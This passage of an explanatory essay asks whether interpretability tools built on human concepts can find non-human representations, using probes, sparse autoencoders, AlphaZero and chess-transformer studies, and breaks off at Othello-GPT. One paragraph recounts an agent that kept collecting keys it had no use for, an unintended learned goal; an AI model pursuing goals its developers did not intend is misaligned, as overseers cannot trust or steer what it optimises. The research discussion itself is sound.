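# Can interpretability built on human concepts find the representations of non-human-like AI systems?

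## What interpretability looks for, and what a non-human ontology would be

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Most current systems are neural networks. Their developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting computation, so researchers have to study it after training to learn how it works.

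Researchers choose the terms they use to describe what they find in a network. They might say that one part "detects French" and another "represents the goal". Such descriptions assume that the network divides up the world roughly as people do. An ontology is the set of distinctions (kinds of things, properties, relations) by which a person or system divides up the world. The human ontology includes dogs, tables and promises. A network that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins also treats some inputs alike and others differently, so it has an ontology in at least this thin sense, but nothing in its training requires that ontology to be the human one.

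Neural networks may use concepts that are unfamiliar to people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites two abilities as signs of this. A language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 predicts the next word of a text better than people do, and other networks predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which no person can do. The inference is plausible but not certain, because a system can outperform people without using unfamiliar concepts. For example, a pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, using a method that people designed.

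### How a network turns an input into activations

Software converts a network's input, such as a text, an image or a chess position, into a list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and in many layers replaces a negative result with zero. If the input is (3, 1), a neuron with weights 2 and −4 and constant 0 produces 2×3 − 4×1 = 2. A neuron with weights −1 and 1 and the same constant produces −2, which becomes 0. A layer made of these two neurons therefore produces the list (2, 0). The last layer's list is the network's output, such as a probability for each possible next word or a score for each chess move.

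An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one point in processing an input. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers can record and change every entry, but they have no key to what the numbers represent.

### Features, circuits and goal representations

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Most neurons do not encode just one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction. An activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and an activation of a thousand numbers is an arrow in a space of a thousand dimensions. On this view, the network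 encodes "French" by stretching the arrow in a particular direction, which may involve many neurons.

A space can hold more such directions than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features whose directions are not at right angles partly register as one another, but this causes little error if they seldom occur together.

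The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues weigh three options. If any function of the input is a feature, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand are features, a chemical regularity that the protein model AlphaFold had learned but chemists had not noticed would not count. They settle for properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. A definition based on human understanding would rule out a non-human ontology before anyone had looked for one. Researchers still use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of circuits among the things they call features.

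A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together compute something identifiable. Circuits describe how a network gets from the features it holds at one point to those it holds at the next. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as causal subgraphs, meaning parts of the network's wiring that affect the result. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of the induction circuit in language models. Given the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the circuit matches the last fragment to its earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "ley", which followed it there.

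Goals are harder to identify. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, of how actions change it, and of how much reward a state brings. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, and adds up the predicted reward. If the reward model robustly encodes outcomes in the world, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. PlaNet's designers gave reward a separate module, so an investigator knows where to look. In a single large network, some direction or pattern with no assigned place might play the same role. In either case, a goal representation is an internal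 structure that encodes the outcomes the agent pursues, so that changing the structure makes the agent pursue different ones.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions in two dimensions

An invented example shows how the main tools work. Suppose that at some point a network holds two numbers, which together encode three properties of a text. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "contains a number" has (−0.6, 0.8), and "is a question" has (−0.6, −0.8). Each direction is an arrow of length 1. French has strength 2 when present, and the other properties have strength 1. When two properties occur together, their arrows, scaled by strength, add.

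A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations. To build a probe for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each one French or not French, records the activations, and fits a weight for each number in them. Training might produce the score "first number minus 1", where a positive score means French.

| Text | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
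| French | (2, 0) | 1 |
| French, with a number | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| English, with a number | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.6 |
| English question | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 |

The probe classifies all four texts correctly, and its weights, (1, 0), are the direction for French. The score in the second row is lower because the arrow for numbers points partly away from the arrow for French, which is the interference that comes with superposition.

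Researchers choose the labels used to train a probe. A researcher who never thinks of labelling questions will not find the direction for questions, however good the probe. Sharkey and colleagues note that probing can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined well enough to build a dataset. Davies and Khakzar note that much early work searched language models for the categories of traditional language processing, such as parts of speech, with no particular reason to think that these were the most important in the model. Researchers also choose the form of the probe, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model that learns to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is in effect a very large probe, and its success does not show that the image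 network represents sentences.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions and the f's, none of them negative, say how strongly each one is present. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, one layer computes the f's from the activation and another adds the directions back together. Training makes the following quantity small:

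loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The factor λ sets how heavily the loss penalises the use of dictionary entries. Take λ = 0.1, a constant of zero, and the French text at (2, 0). A dictionary that contains (1, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly with one entry at strength 2, so the loss is 0.2. A dictionary that instead contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, but it needs both entries at strength 1.67, so the loss is about 0.33. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. Over many texts, the penalty favours directions that recur on their own. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries in this way, using 8 billion recorded activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

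The penalty also introduces the assumption that activations are sums of separate directions, few of them active at a time. A network's activations need not have this structure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. An SAE can cover the circle with separate directions, but the fact that Sunday leads back to Monday is in how those directions are arranged, not in any single one.

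Human concepts come back in when someone has to name the entries. The usual method is to collect the inputs on which an entry is most active and ask a person, or another language model, what they have in common. Davies and Khakzar observe that this moves the work of labelling from before training to after it. They describe the best-known success, an entry in one of Anthropic's models that is strongly active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. The entry is also weakly active for other famous bridges and San Francisco landmarks, which its name leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues report a more worrying result from the language model BERT, where annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the top examples came from. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing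 Vocabulary*, prefer new words to borrowed human ones. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a new word for whatever it tracks, as a reminder that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Neither a probe nor an SAE shows that the network uses what it finds. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an activation and seeing what changes downstream. Suppose they take the French text with a number in it, at (1.4, 0.8), and set the first entry to 0. If the next layer computes three times the first entry, its result drops from 4.2 to 0. If it computes three times the second entry, the result stays at 2.4, so the direction for French played no part in it. The probe's score is 0.4 whichever entry the next layer uses.

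A common variant, patching, copies in an activation from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe replacing activations for "the capital of France is" with those for "the capital of Italy is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This method identifies the parts that carry the difference between the two prompts. It misses whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so the researcher's choice of prompts determines what the method can find. Searches for circuits depend on a similar choice, since someone has to specify the circuit's task. Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a full-sized language model had required researchers to write down the algorithm first.

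Researchers looking for goals have to choose what counts as one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It might even be tracking only something yellow, in which case "cheese" is the observer's description and matches nothing inside the mouse. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. Classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring goals from weights, but it tells us less about activations. The networks also only sorted points and weren't steering towards anything,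 so the result is limited as evidence about goals.

Behaviour alone does not settle the question either. An agent that misses its target may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines this possibility by using probes to decode a map of a grid world from the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The map lets researchers judge the agent's moves by the information the agent had, but the experimenters still chose which categories to decode.

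### Four things that people call alien

Writers on AI use "alien" to mean different things, only some of which threaten interpretability. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish the main meanings.

Calling an AI system "non-human-like" can refer to its abilities and origin. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes systems that come from a process unlike the one that produced human minds, and that surpass people on more and more dimensions without being directly comparable to them. A system could fit this description and still use concepts that people share.

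"Alien" can also describe a goal. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys during training. The test reversed this, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Nobody intended this odd goal, but "collect keys" describes it well.

An idea can be alien in the sense that people are unlikely to think of it. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method that uses two models to find such ideas. One scores whether a combination of ideas makes a coherent research direction, and the other scores how likely existing researchers are to come up with it. The method looks for combinations that are coherent but unlikely. Once someone writes such a proposal down, scientists can read and judge it like any other.

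The strongest use concerns the distinctions themselves. Pierucci and colleagues propose that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. People can have an adequate concept without a word for it. English speakers, for example, can tell light blue from dark blue without the separate everyday words that Russian has for them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) offers a version that researchers can measure. It treats a concept as a set of inputs, and calls a neuron a machine-only concept if nothing in the human vocabulary names its set. The result depends on how large a vocabulary the researcher supplies, and a machine-only concept might later get a name. Hewitt and colleagues also think that machines have concepts that people lack, but they expect people to be able to learn at least some of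 them, given new words and enough examples.

Actual cases can be hard to classify. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflects a general concept that people do not yet have. It could be an idea that a good teacher could explain in an afternoon, or a distinction that cannot be explained without giving the whole computation. The move alone is evidence of AlphaGo's ability, but it does not show which of these is true.

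### Identification and interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues argue that identifying a representation is separate from interpreting it, so researchers could find a distinction that a network uses even if nobody could put it into words. Identification means locating a representation reproducibly and showing that it affects the computation. Interpretation means saying in human concepts what it stands for.

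A representation is an internal structure that varies reliably with something and that the system uses in its later computation. Defining a property of the activations is not enough, since any set of activations defines some property, including pointless ones such as "the first number lies between 1.31 and 1.32". Researchers can identify a representation without naming it. They have done so when they can say how to locate it, get the same pattern again across a range of inputs, and intervene on it with stable effects.

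Suppose an SAE yields an entry that is active on a clause in a contract, a chess opening and one step of a recipe. Strengthening it changes the model's next words in the same way every time, but five annotators each give it a different name. Researchers have then identified something without interpreting it. They have not shown that it is alien, because the entry might be a blend of several ordinary features that the SAE failed to separate, or the annotators might lack the specialist knowledge needed to recognize the pattern. Researchers can also have an interpretation without having identified anything it describes, as when a probe detects a familiar property that the network never uses.

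### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on whether concepts translate

How much this matters depends on how far the concepts of advanced AI systems will overlap with human ones, and researchers who worry about the same dangers disagree on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, has written that an AI's thoughts do not consist of human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, looks for the one difference in belief that explains most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at certain concepts because of how the world is structured.

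If the hypothesis fails badly, Wentworth argues, a faithful translation of "human" or "do what I mean" into the system's internal terms would be extremely long or would not exist. Interpretability would then find at best weak correlations that break down in new situations. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation, and researchers can hope to find them inside the system. He thinks the second case is more likely, and gives Yudkowsky's view on this point a weight of perhaps 10–20%.

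This is Wentworth's reconstruction, and he does not claim that Yudkowsky would endorse it. Yudkowsky's reply under the post is more graded. He expects some overlap in concepts used to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts tied to action, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", since a system without anything like effort may have no such category. He considers human values and the willingness to accept correction heavily reflective, so the overlap would be smallest for the concepts most important to safety. He also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably aim a system at a chosen target, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth doubts that this is where they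 disagree, because he does not expect present-style training to manage that either.

One commenter objected to the point about values, arguing that any system that predicts people well has to model what they want, so human values should be represented fairly explicitly inside it. That would help interpretability, though it would not mean the system shares those values.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* instead expects the divergence in physics and mathematics, where it argues that an advanced system would replace human concepts, as human scientists keep doing. The system would probably keep something close to the human concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to sort dogs from other things. Yudkowsky's example, the electron, belongs to physics, where the essay expects human concepts to be replaced. Both predictions concern systems more capable than any that existed when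 they were made. They are hard to test on language models, which learn from human writing and would pick up many human categories whichever prediction is right. A system that learned its subject without human examples gives a cleaner comparison.

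## AlphaZero: chess concepts learned without human games

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games or strategy advice, and it became stronger than any human player. People have written about chess for centuries, so researchers have an unusually full list of human concepts to compare with what AlphaZero learned.

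AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with a forecast of the game's result. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to examine many possible continuations before the program moves. The program trains by playing itself, using search to choose its moves. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured and its forecasts closer to the games' actual results.

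### Human concepts in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and material (the total value of the pieces). They also wrote 116 concepts of their own.

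For most concepts, the researchers ran about 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activations at each of its 20 main layers. They fitted a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that kept most of its weights at zero, and scored it on new positions. They repeated this for copies of the network saved at different points in training, up to a million steps. The results show when in training a concept became readable and at which layers.

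A probe might compute a concept directly from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to a network with random weights for comparison. Probes for many concepts scored low on both and much higher on the trained network, so training had made those concepts easier to read. Scores typically stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Across the trained network's layers, scores rose over roughly the first ten and then levelled off.

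Familiar concepts also partly predicted AlphaZero's forecasts. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted the network's forecast from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After the network had trained for 128,000 steps, the formula's piece values were close to the ones beginners learn.

A second training run from a different random start acquired the concepts in much the same way. Opening choices varied more between runs. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move that human experts consider equally good. The agreement on concepts only weakly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because two systems with the same design are not very different from each other.

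The match with human concepts was incomplete. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some very large errors, and in 12 of the worst it was too favourable to White. In all 12 positions, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the errors arise because the two engines handle exchanges differently. Stockfish has separate code that plays exchanges out to the end, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for them, while AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. The "human concept" in this case was a programmer's formula, and a strong player would also have noticed that the queen could be captured.

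Other concepts became harder to predict from the activations later in training or in deeper layers. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict and then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, its score for material became harder to predict from the later layers. Imbalance, Stockfish's correction for particular combinations of pieces, could be predicted from early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's forecast. The researchers also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

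These are correlations. McGrath and colleagues did not change any activations, so they did not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts they could read.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) looks for what those probes could not find. The paper uses H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. Most interpretability research studies their overlap, but this paper targets M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. Both sets include abilities and concepts, so M − H covers new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as well as distinctions that nobody has drawn before.

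They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. Inside the network, they assume, a concept is a direction, which they write as a list of numbers v. To find one without human labels, they use AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search settles on a best line of play and also examines worse ones. If the best line is better because it increases something, such as the activity of the pieces, there may be a direction along which its activations score higher at every move. The method looks for the simplest such direction:

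minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same depth of a worse line, T is the length of the lines, and d is how many numbers the activation contains. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If the point of the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The full method compares the chosen line with several worse lines that branch off after different numbers of moves, j:

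v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t up to T and every j up to T − 5

The extra comparisons rule out directions that separate one pair of lines by chance. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

An invented example with three-number activations shows what the minimisation does. Suppose the chosen line has activation (3, 1, 2) after one move and (4, 2, 0) after two, while the worse line has (1, 1, 1) and then (2, 1, 1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 higher after each move. The vector (0, 2, 1) meets this requirement, giving scores of 4 against 3 both times. So does (0.5, 0, 0), which gives 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1. The entries of the first vector add up to 3 and those of the second to 0.5, so the method picks the second, which uses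 only one number from the activation.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by using positions from its games where two strong versions of the network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 60% against the weaker one.

To choose which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered, called the rank. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. At layer 23, they covered 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw positions differed by only two, 728 against 730, so the gap arises inside the network. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that M − H is not empty. The evidence is indirect, because AlphaZero's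 games may contain more unusual arrangements of the same pieces, which a network could turn into extra directions without having any concept of them.

### The teachability and novelty filters

An activation at layer 19 contains 16,384 numbers, and a single position gives far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will usually satisfy them all, whether or not it means anything. Most of the work is therefore deciding which vectors to keep.

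Schut and colleagues first kept only the vectors that they could use to teach another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

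A student might improve just because its teacher is stronger, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the training may have improved their chess in general as well as teaching them one concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. From the activations on human games, the researchers calculated a set of basic directions, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and they did the same for AlphaZero's games, giving u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They then asked how well k directions from each set could rebuild v:

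novelty = min over β of ‖v − (β₁u₁ʰ + … + βₖuₖʰ)‖² − min over γ of ‖v − (γ₁u₁ᵃ + … + γₖuₖᵃ)‖²

The first term is the error in the best possible reconstruction of the vector from the human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is more accurate. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

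The H in this formula is a proxy for human knowledge. It records how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from grandmasters' games. If players understand an idea but rarely use it, because their opponents avoid it or because it is risky under time pressure, the filter could count it as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero plays Qc1, a quiet queen move that begins a slow transfer of the pieces to the other side of the board. The move relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero evaluates the transfer as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that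 any such label oversimplifies it.

The researchers tested whether four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn concepts like this one from examples. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, a player tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In the second phase, the player studied the same positions along with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, the player tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, as a test. The players never saw a name for any concept.

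| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation, so the average is less certain than their figure suggests.

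A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues report no comparison group. The players might have learned from the second phase that AlphaZero's answers tend to be quiet and surprising, and looked for that kind of move in the third. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, and argue that players at this level search for non-obvious moves anyway. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second phase would have helped to separate these explanations, and the experiment with student networks included that control.

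Studies of what people learn from machines can include comparison groups. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation, and the others had only people. The machines' strategies persisted after the machines were gone when people rarely discovered those strategies on their own but could easily learn them and pass them on. The task was much simpler than grandmaster chess.

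Even where teaching worked, what the players had learned is unclear. One grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept with two published examples. In the first example, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn. Black's pawn is then on h6, where it weakens the king's position. This lets White soundly give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would lose the game without the pawn on h6.

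In the second example, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. A chess player can follow the plans in both examples in ordinary terms, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to specify what the two plans have in common. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies an idea, because it lacks human habits about which ideas are relevant to a position. If so, much of what they found would be concepts people already have, applied in positions where people wouldn't usually use them.

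### What a teachability test leaves out

Hewitt and colleagues read the study as showing that the concepts were alien but learnable. However, the study kept only teachable concepts, so it could not have found any that were alien and unlearnable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes interpretability as resting on the conjecture that AI systems have few or no untranslatable concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The grandmaster study cannot test this conjecture. The 97.6% figure also does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because a vector could fail by fitting only one position or by giving the student nothing useful to learn.

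The student was also an AlphaZero network, with the same design and much of the same training as its teacher. A concept that one such network could easily learn from another might still be very hard for a person. A weak network might also fail to learn a concept from a few examples that would be enough for a grandmaster.

The method would miss some concepts before applying either filter. It searches only for single directions, so it would not find a concept that the network represents non-linearly, such as along a curve. It also penalises directions spread over many neurons, which superposition can produce.

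Teachability is still a useful test when someone passes it, because no one has to put the concept into words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses a similar standard called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it by communicating what it has learned in a form that measurably improves a person's performance. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't improve performance would fail.

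*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person predicts after a lesson whether the machine's concept is present in each of several new chess positions. Schut and colleagues asked their players for the best move, which someone might find for a reason unrelated to the concept. If a player could reliably pick out the positions where the vector applies, it would be harder to explain the result by general alertness to surprising moves.

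### Do late layers become alien?

McGrath and colleagues found that several human concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper decline in a different network and draws a much stronger conclusion. This network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers. It reads a position and then a move as a line of 79 symbols, and has a separate activation for each symbol at each of its 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without any search. Its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), so it did not teach itself as AlphaZero did.

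Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights that pawns protect deep in enemy territory). The best probes were typically about 80–85% accurate in the early layers but 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would give 50%. They describe the early layers as human-like and the late layers as alien.

They also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. When they trained a probe on standard chess and tested it on the variant, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network had memorised patterns without understanding the concepts. But the drop could also come from the probe, which may have relied on features that merely correlate with outposts in standard positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did even worse for several concepts,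 which is unsurprising with only 40 positions per concept.

The decline with depth has several explanations that do not involve non-human thinking. The network may discard information it no longer uses. Its last layers have to evaluate a move, and once an earlier layer has accounted for a knight outpost, later layers need not keep representing it. Imbalance seems to fade in AlphaZero for this reason, since that concept had almost no bearing on the network's prediction.

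The information may also still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Suppose a layer encodes an outpost by giving two numbers the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "outpost" while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "no outpost". No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these groups, although a later layer could easily separate them. A linear probe's score measures how well a concept can be decoded linearly, so it can fall while the network keeps all the information.

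The probes may also have been applied in the wrong place. Two of the three kinds read only the activation at the symbol for the move, and information about the board could remain at the other 78. The third kind read all 79, but it was a small network, with about 2,100 adjustable numbers, that began by blending the symbols using one fixed set of weights. With suitable settings, it could have ignored the other symbols and closely copied one of the simpler probes, but it scored 57–67% on standard chess, where that simpler probe scored 71–82%. Training evidently failed to find such settings, so low scores from this probe are poor evidence that a concept is absent.

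Lomasov and colleagues did not report the comparisons with raw input and random weights that McGrath and colleagues used, so even the high early scores may partly reflect information from the board that any network would preserve. They also did not intervene on the network, so they did not show that it uses the human concepts in its early layers. If it does not, there is little reason to call those layers human-like.

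Other chess networks give more direct reasons to doubt that deeper layers hold more alien concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, which imitates human players at whatever Elo rating the user selects. Litman switched off its 128 attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) one at a time and measured the effect on the score of a particular move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered were deeper on average. The shift was largest, at 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network, for knight forks that attack king and queen together. Chess players have a name for this tactic and teach it to beginners. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so human tactics in its deeper layers are less surprising than they would be in AlphaZero's.

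Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, is a closer comparison. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its computation into sparse features with a relative of the SAE. They wrote rules in chess terms for selected features and checked how well each rule fitted. The rule for one feature at layer 13 picks out squares from which the player's own queen or rook can give check. About 65% of the feature's activations fit the rule, and the feature is active on 75% of the squares that the rule picks out. Another feature at the same layer marks certain pawn captures that give check or win a queen. Its activations fit its rule 74% of the time, but it is active in only 8% of the cases that the rule covers. Lin and colleagues suggest that low coverage often means the network divides a category more finely than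 their rule does. In that case, the human label is roughly right but leaves out whatever distinguishes those 8% from the rest.

They also found that the information behind a decision gathers on the move's starting and ending squares, and that nearly all of it is there by layer 14. Leela's design encourages this, because the network calculates each move's score from those two squares. For this reason alone, a probe applied to other squares could fail to detect a strategic concept in the late layers.

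Unlike Lomasov and colleagues, Lin and colleagues changed the activations of features inside Leela's network. In one position White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network, playing without search, gave that move only 29% probability. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, the probability fell to 9%. When they instead removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 91%. The pawn had led the network to overvalue a defensive continuation. No strong player would make this mistake, but every step that Lin and colleagues traced can be described in ordinary chess terms.

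The researchers could not interpret all of the features. They think some may be errors in their decomposition, some may need more than one direction to describe, and others may reflect properties of the whole board that people find hard to recognize.

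## Othello and modular addition: small networks whose variables can be checked

When researchers can't interpret a feature in a chess network, they can't easily tell whether the problem lies in the network, the method or their own vocabulary. Simpler tasks give them more ground truth, meaning independent knowledge against which they can check an explanation. In the board game Othello, a short program can work out what is on every square after any sequence of moves. In modular addition, researchers can try every possible input and study nearly every weight in the network.

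### Othello-GPT and the wrong pair of labels

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and Black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

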